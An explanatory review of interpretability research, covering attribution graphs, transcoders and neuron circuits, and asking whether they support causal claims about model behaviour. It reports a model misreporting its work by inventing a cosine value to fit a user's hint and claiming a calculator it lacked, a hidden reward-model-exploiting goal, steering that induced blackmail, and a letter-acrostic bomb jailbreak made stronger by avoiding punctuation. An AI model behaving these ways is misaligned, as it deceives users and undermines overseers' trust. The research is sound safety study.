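No tool improved on the transcript alone, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini significantly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and for the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool uses and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but none of this helped. The transcript-only score of about 0.81 left room for improvement, so these results are strong evidence against these three tools for this task.

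The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The SAE changed the predictor's yes-or-no verdict on 13% of true claims and 8% of false ones, usually to say that the edit would make no difference. Such changes introduced errors on true claims and corrected errors on false ones, so they roughly cancelled out.

The NLA's descriptions show why the tools did not help. They usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one misleading case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default for a different tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

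Tools of this kind did better on models with planted flaws, where narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces unrelated to the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is something in the prompt, so we would expect to find it in the activations.

### How far the result applies to system cards

Anyone who can run CHIVE's experiments can get the answer without an interpretability tool. In system cards, developers use these tools mainly for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness affected a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools might do better on such questions in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

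Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model may represent what it is doing more distinctly when it writes code to fool a grader. System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it knew its code was concealing something, and a tool may detect such a state even if it can't predict the effect of an edit. Finally, CHIVE measures average performance, while assessors can focus on transcripts where a tool's output is unusually specific.

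But claims about belief often imply a causal claim. The researchers point out that learning a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. A tool may also detect a representation of deception that formed after the act, rather than an intention to deceive. Most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with those of someone who read only the transcript, so it is hard to know how much the tool added. The researchers still value the tools as evidence about internal states, but conclude that causal claims based on their outputs should be treated as only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

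The Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessment included such a test. Its best evidence that evaluation awareness affected behaviour came from steering, not from the latents' labels. CHIVE excluded steering, so its result doesn't undermine that finding. However, the steering also worked with directions derived from pairs of prompts, which don't require a sparse dictionary.

A common defence of these tools is that they only need to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published NLA case studies, including the answers in Russian and the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. A developer who has already noticed a strange behaviour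 may therefore get the right hypothesis by asking a language model. The test doesn't cover searches for behaviour that nobody has noticed, such as scanning many transcripts for unusual latents.

The activations could contain the missing link between cause and behaviour in a form that current tools fail to extract. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that activations may inherently lack some of the information needed to answer causal questions, in which case an investigator would need to examine the model's weights or trace the circuits that connect one activation to the next.

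## Tracing a model's steps with transcoders

To connect one activation to the next, a researcher has to account for what the layer between them does. Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. An SAE trained on that stream can show that "Texas" and "capital" are both present at some point, but it doesn't show how the next MLP uses them. A transcoder approximates the MLP's computation, so researchers can use it to follow the steps between a prompt and an answer.

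### Imitating an MLP

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain why it is hard to connect an SAE that describes an MLP's input to one that describes its output. An SAE latent usually involves very many neurons, and how each neuron responds to it depends on what else is in the text. If a researcher finds that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence, they can't tell from that whether it would do so in another sentence, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

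A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. If x is the MLP's input and y is its output,

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Row i of E, written eᵢ, is the direction that latent i responds to. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the direction it adds to the residual stream. The direct influence of latent i on latent j in a later layer, for the same token, is then

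zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activity zᵢ changes from text to text, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed after training. If dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ is (1, 0), the product is 0.6, and an activity of 2 contributes 1.2 to latent j in any text.

Researchers can sometimes interpret a latent from such fixed weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate one latent in GPT-2 small. Fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski" scored highest, so the latent apparently responds to Eastern European surnames.

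Transcoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind, the researchers judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also reproduced the original model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did at the same sparsity.

### Latents that write to several layers

Models often repeat and strengthen the same information over several layers. If each layer has its own transcoder, a graph of the model's steps fills up with near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

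z_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) z_1 + D(2→ℓ) z_2 + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ

JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. D(1→ℓ) holds the directions that latents in layer 1 write into layer ℓ. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(C n_ℓ,ᵢ z_ℓ,ᵢ)

Here C is a constant, and n_ℓ,ᵢ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the directions that latent i writes to. The tanh function rises steeply and then levels off at 1, so once a latent is strongly active, further activation adds little to the penalty.

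On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path in which every latent stood for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed these into latents in the first layer. In one comparison, paths from prompt to answer averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a CLT with 30 million latents. Its first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both would give the same answer, so the researchers built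 an attribution graph to find out which the model did.

The construction starts by replacing every MLP with the CLT and leaving attention unchanged, which produces a replacement model. Its outputs often differ from the original model's because small errors grow from layer to layer. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest CLT chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

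For a particular prompt, the researchers then add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct at each layer and token. In the graph, these corrections appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The corrections guarantee that the replacement model's output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the CLT has found the right steps.

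The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. What remains between one latent and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The influence of source s on target t is

A(s→t) = z_s w(s→t)

where the weight w adds up every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention. All the influences on a latent sum to its value before the threshold is applied.

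For example, suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from "Texas", 0.6 from "say a capital", 0.2 directly from "Dallas" and −0.1 from an error node. The total is 1.9, so the latent is active if its threshold is 1. Without the input from "Texas", the total would be 0.7 and the latent would be inactive.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs and convert each node's inputs into shares. In the example, "Texas" supplies 1.2 of 2.1, or 57%. If the "Austin" latent in turn supplies half of the input to the answer, the share of "Texas" along that path is 0.57 × 0.5, or about 29%. With all the shares in a table S, the total influence over paths of every length is

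B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group nodes with similar roles by hand, using some subjective judgement. For example, they put a latent for Texas law and government in the "Texas" group because only its connection with Texas mattered for this prompt. They settled the labels and groups before testing them.

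In the finished graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "capital" activated "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promoted "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model seemed to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The findings so far describe the replacement, so the team then intervened in the original model. They inhibited a group of latents by setting each to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "say a capital" produced answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, the team replaced the "Texas" latents with the "California" latents from a version of the prompt that named Oakland instead of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin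 can't explain.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reported finding the same step through Texas in graphs for Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. The graphs also contained shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

Some interventions are much weaker tests than this one. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, inhibiting a latent is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the latents it directly influences, because the prediction and the experiment use the same fixed weights. Effects further along the chain and changes in the answer are the informative results. The researchers tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and typically used the range with the largest effect.

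In a broader check of 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. When the researchers disturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, their responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A long chain of steps therefore needs more testing than a short one.

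### A jailbreak and a made-up calculation

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Four of these cases concern problems that safety researchers care about.

One was a jailbreak that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to join the first letters of four words, spelling "bomb", and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to comply, then broke off at the start of its next sentence. In the graph for that word, separate groups of latents promoted separate letters, and nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb. That would explain why the model did not refuse at once.

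The graphs include only active latents, so they did not explain why the model still failed to refuse after writing the word. The researchers compared them with the graph for a direct request and hypothesized that the model had not yet connected the word with the request to make something. Activating a latent for making bombs just after the word, at ten times its later strength, could make the model refuse immediately. Activating latents for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to only 6%.

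A second hypothesis was that the model was waiting for a new sentence before refusing. In the graph, latents for new sentences promoted "However", the word that began its refusal. When the team suppressed those latents with attention frozen, the model mostly skipped "However" and refused directly, but when attention was free to respond, it kept complying. The new-sentence latents seem to matter, but mainly through attention, which the graph leaves out. Asking the model to avoid punctuation also made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, and that test requires no access to the model's internals.

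In another case, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly, but it gave a value of 0.8, which makes the product 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Inhibiting the latents for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, which confirmed that they contributed to it.

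When the team changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. On a similar problem that the model could solve, with the square root of 0.64, it always reached the correct answer. This comparison requires only prompts, and it shows that the reasoning depended on the hint. The graph also revealed the backward division, but it did not show why the model relied on the hint, which again involves attention.

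Without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one. They also note that they had a clear idea of what they would find in these examples, and that an auditor might not.

### A hallucination and a hidden goal

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin. The graphs suggested that latents for being unable to answer are active by default in any conversation with a user, and that latents for familiar people and known answers suppress them. The researchers had to compare the two prompts to find this, because a suppressed latent doesn't appear in the graph.

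Activating the "known answer" latents for Batkin made the model name a sport, seemingly at random. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the latents for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the effects generally required strengths far above normal. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

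"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also explains a real error. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" latents were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When these latents were inhibited strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues had already used SAEs to find latents for known and unknown people and shown that they affect whether a model answers. The graphs also showed that the model declines by default and how familiar names override that default.

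The fourth case used the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. The researchers already knew the model's hidden goal, and they trained a new CLT on data that included the fictional documents about errors in reward models. One latent responded to those errors. It was active on all 100 short prompts in a chat format, but on only 1 of the 100 without the format. This suggests that the goal had become part of the assistant's character. The researchers got this result by measuring the latent's activity and did not need a graph.

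The graphs connected that latent and five related ones to particular habits, such as adding a verse about the poem itself after writing a poem. Inhibiting these six latents lowered the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, 42% of the model's continuations told the user to call the emergency services about crimes and 56% encouraged voting. Inhibition reduced these to 6% and 0%.

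The model also recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The graph for this answer contained a weak path through the latents for reward-model errors and stronger paths that bypassed them. The researchers inferred that training had given the model a separate habit of mentioning chocolate with any recipe. A list of active latents would not have suggested this distinction. Inhibiting the reward-model latents changed the answer to "vegetables", which confirms the weak path but does not test the separate habit.

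In all four cases, interventions supported at least one connection the graph had suggested. It is harder to judge whether the graphs led researchers to these explanations faster than other methods would have. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear in one or two hours when the method works. They say that many results surprised them, but they did not record their expectations beforehand or run a blinded comparison.

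### Missing attention and unexplained errors

Freezing attention makes some graphs almost useless. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the choice to a latent active on the text after the "B", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three latents for correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the choice.

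Researchers have since tried to extend the graphs to attention. An attention head, one of several units in each attention layer, decides how much the current token should draw on an earlier one by multiplying a "query" from the first by a "key" from the second. If latents with activities aᵢ and directions uᵢ make up the current token's activation, and latents with activities bⱼ and directions vⱼ make up the earlier one's, the score splits into pairs:

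score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (Quᵢ · Kvⱼ)

Q and K are the head's own weight matrices. Examining every pair of latents is difficult because 100 active latents at each of two tokens produce 10,000 terms for a single head. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained attention patterns through interactions between latents and added the results to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, announced circuit tracing with attention on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in April 2026.

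Another approach is to simplify the attention itself, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did by training GPT-2 further so that its attention used fewer connections. Graphs of the modified model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads to account for 90% of the total influence. However, these graphs explain only the modified model, so a developer would have to deploy that version for the explanation to apply. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead traces attention in the original model and needs no replacement.

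Error nodes can hide the important steps too. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. This gap is a problem because people who attack models often write unusual text.

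The replacement score is the share of the influence on an answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt through latents rather than to error nodes. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with separate transcoders. With the open software library *CLT-Forge* (2026), it reached about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

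In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025, which was about half as high. They used varied text and left out the easy tokens, whereas the 2026 prompts all concerned how an AI agent stores and uses its memories.

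### Steps that the dictionary skips

A CLT can reconstruct every layer perfectly and still get the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small artificial network whose workings the researchers knew. The network takes four inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares each pair, and its second layer combines the results. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT reproduced both layers using only latents in the first. Those latents wrote the second layer's result directly, so the two-step calculation looked like a single step.

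The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose C and all activities are 1, and a first-layer latent writes to its own layer with a direction of length 1. If it also writes to the second layer with length 1, the combined length is √2 and the penalty is tanh(1.41), or about 0.89. Using a separate latent for the second layer gives a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. The shortcut has the lower penalty, and no term in the loss rewards the correct number of steps.

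The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a sign of this problem in the Copenhagen example, where per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder's graph omitted this. Per-layer transcoders can't write directly to later layers, so they avoid this shortcut, but their graphs are longer and leave more error unexplained. Comparing both kinds of graph would be a sensible precaution when the number of steps matters.

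The bias is towards leaving steps out, so it doesn't undermine the Texas finding, where the CLT showed a middle step and the swap to California confirmed it. Claims that a step is absent are much less secure, including the claims that the model never combined the letters of "bomb" before writing the word and that it made no attempt to calculate the cosine.

Transcoders can also split up a structure that the model represents as a whole. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain latents that work like entries in a table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that a graph records how a model handled one prompt, and finding a general method requires combining many related prompts.

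Even a correct graph can mislead if its labels are too coarse. In May 2026, Anthropic described two CLT latents that both appeared to stand for green. Inhibiting the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", but inhibiting the second didn't affect that answer. The second mainly influenced later latents for colour codes used in programming, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

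The researchers then tested whether these downstream connections help predict which of several similar latents will affect an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in ten deliberately difficult groups, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5. It scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions of the latents, which is only slightly better than guessing. Adding the downstream connections improved the score modestly, to 0.355.

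### Graphs and safety decisions

In an audit example from the same update, several latents in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation. Steering towards that latent made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario where it normally refuses, while steering towards the others did not. The researchers say this kind of analysis helps them decide where to focus their monitoring. The analysis relied on connections between latents across many texts, and they did not report that it changed how Anthropic trained or released the model.

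Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs, alongside SAEs and activation oracles, in the pre-release alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the rigged calculator case, a graph helped the researchers understand a fault they had already noticed.

There is no clear public example of a graph changing a decision to release, restrict or retrain a model. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues advised against relying on the graphs for such decisions. They wrote that if their method found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe, because there was a significant chance that they had missed one.

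## Tracing the same steps through ordinary neurons

Researchers have to train a cross-layer transcoder before they can draw a graph with it, and anything it fails to reconstruct ends up in error nodes. Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids both problems. Interpretability researchers had mostly ruled this out because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that circuits, the sets of connected units that account for a particular behaviour, were about as small when built from neurons as when built from SAE latents.

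### Activations instead of outputs

In a recent model such as Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP works in two stages. It first computes one activation for each of its 14,336 neurons. For an input x, neuron k computes

hₖ = gₖ σ(gₖ) uₖ

Here gₖ and uₖ are two weighted sums of the numbers in x, and σ turns gₖ into a value between 0 and 1. The factor gₖ σ(gₖ) works as a gate. When gₖ is strongly negative, this factor is close to zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing. When gₖ is positive, the activation has the same sign as uₖ. In the second stage, each neuron multiplies its activation by its own fixed direction, and the MLP's output is the sum of these contributions.

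Earlier comparisons of SAEs with "neurons" treated the individual numbers in a layer's output as the neurons. If only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the output is (1.2, 1.6). Counting output numbers then gives two active units, although the model used one. In a real model, one neuron's contribution can be spread over thousands of output numbers.

Arora and colleagues therefore used the activations from the first stage. They expected these to work better because the model applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons than with individual output numbers.

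### How much credit each neuron gets

The main test used pairs of prompts, such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. The credit for a neuron with activation v on the original prompt and v′ on the altered one is

A = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

The last factor is a slope, which measures how fast m rises as the neuron's activation increases. If the activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and the slope is 0.2, the neuron gets a credit of 0.4.

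In a deep network the slope can change a lot between v′ and v. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points in between, but earlier work had found it noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each of which takes a separate backward pass. They got better results from RelP, which needs only one. RelP freezes the attention patterns and rescaling factors, much as researchers do when building transcoder graphs, and also freezes σ(gₖ) inside each neuron.

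Most of the remaining calculation is linear, but each neuron still multiplies gₖ by uₖ, so multiplying the input by the slope would count the neuron's contribution twice. Suppose g = 2x, u = x and σ is frozen at 0.88. At x = 1, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1 = 1.76, but its slope with respect to x is 3.52, so the input times the slope is double the activation. RelP halves the slope at every such product, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. The freezing affects only the scores, and the researchers tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

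### About 100 neurons for a verb

To test a circuit, the team kept its neurons as they were and set all the others to their average activation over a dataset. Then they did the reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping the rest. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit alone, R for the rest alone and ∅ for the model with everything averaged. The two measures are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

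completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to perform the task without it. If the full model scores 5, the averaged model 1, the circuit alone 4.6 and the rest of the model alone 1.4, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

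The prompts followed four patterns, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, the researchers chose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. For comparison, they built circuits from public SAEs and let those circuits include error terms.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output numbers, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. With RelP, they were about as small as the SAE circuits. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron counts separately at each token, so the 200 came from roughly 2.75 million candidates on a six-token prompt. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where widening the SAEs had little effect on the size of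 their circuits.

The connections were far less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read. The task, choosing between two forms of a verb, is also about as simple as a language task can be, so a small circuit here is only modest evidence about the behaviours that worry safety researchers.

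Arora and colleagues did not include transcoders in this test, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared them with neurons using the replacement score. A graph that uses every neuron has no error and scores 1, but a readable graph has to drop most neurons, and the dropped ones count as error. On 30 prompts, Google's public Gemma Scope transcoders with 10 to 100 active units scored higher than the same number of neurons, while TopK transcoders did not. A well-trained transcoder can therefore still give a more compact graph, although the paper's subtitle describes many transcoder latents as "neurons in disguise".

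### Dallas and Austin again

For a task with several steps, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens and excluded 12 that were active on every task, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

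They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling changed the top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups, all except the group for "state". On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

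So the intermediate step can also be found in the neurons of a different model, without a dictionary. But the team knew which groups to look for, chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand, and picked a steering strength for each group. An investigator without the transcoder result as a guide might have found the step harder to identify.

The neurons' labels would not always have helped. Choi and colleagues had produced them in 2024 by having a language model write 20 descriptions for each neuron and keeping the one that best predicted its activity. One neuron in the "Dallas" group had a label mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group had a label about words ending in "un". In the verb task, the most important neuron at the subject noun had two labels. The one for its positive activations was about "podem", Portuguese for "they can", and the one for its negative activations was a vague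 description of objects and concepts. The researchers had to read examples to see that the negative activations marked plural subjects in English.

In addition problems, the team again found neurons with clear roles but poor labels. They used 10,000 sums to look for neurons whose credit showed the answer's last digit, and found at least one strong match for each of the ten digits. A neuron for sums ending in 7 had a label about years such as 1797 and 2017. As a check, they also looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by numbers such as 3 and 7, which should not matter for decimal addition, and found none. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had seen final-digit latents in transcoder graphs, and other researchers had already found the corresponding neurons.

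### How many neurons have one job

A circuit made of neurons is useful only if people can tell what the neurons do. In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they usually can. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because they add opposite directions and often occur in different contexts. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

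According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to mix concepts started by detecting one concept and expanded to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it combined unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether those are extra jobs is a matter of judgement. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues' warning about convincing labels also applies.

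A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports harder tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that occasionally activated for tornadoes.

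Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. More impressively, when the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with activity simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, at least for strong activations. A description that merely sounded plausible would be unlikely to do that.

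The sparsity figure looks less favourable across a wider range of models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if their loss could rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
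| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These are the neurons a model needs for everything it does with a token, and a circuit for one answer can be much smaller. But the trend suggests that neuron graphs will get harder to read as models grow. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by type. Goodfire's model may be different, because its router depends much less on what the token is.

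### What a neuron adds

The original objection to neurons concerned what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the token "John". Its automated label, which describes only when it is active, does not mention the name.

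The researchers used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read a neuron's direction as words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each later number changes when an earlier one changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get a fixed conversion for each layer. The researchers then tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

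In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a share of individual cases, not of neurons with more than one function, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's 90%. The finding also depends on the J-lens. In October, Anthropic reported that some token positions add a lot of noise to the J-lens average, and that an improved version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

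A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an investigator tracing a circuit can compare neurons in different layers without working out a new interpretation for each layer. Facts were spread across neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so an investigator could still read the fact from them, but only by examining many.

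Neurons have also done reasonably well in safety tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick relevant neurons, without training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, a task for which earlier studies used crosscoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes a safety-relevant graph from Gemma 3 27B, with neurons for apology and distress that were found by tracing what a direction for distress influenced.

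### What neurons may still miss

A graph that includes every neuron has no error nodes. But RelP freezes attention, as the transcoder method does, so both graphs leave a large gap by not showing how the model computes its attention patterns. A neuron graph would probably have been no better than the transcoder graph at showing how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 1945 as the right answer.

Goodfire's descriptions also work less well on weak activations, and an average loss that hardly changes can hide a large change on a few unusual texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the company had used and suggested testing jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The suggestion is fair because attackers often write strange text. For the scrambled request that filled a transcoder graph with error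 nodes, a neuron graph would at least list the neurons involved, but nobody knows whether their usual descriptions would hold for such input.

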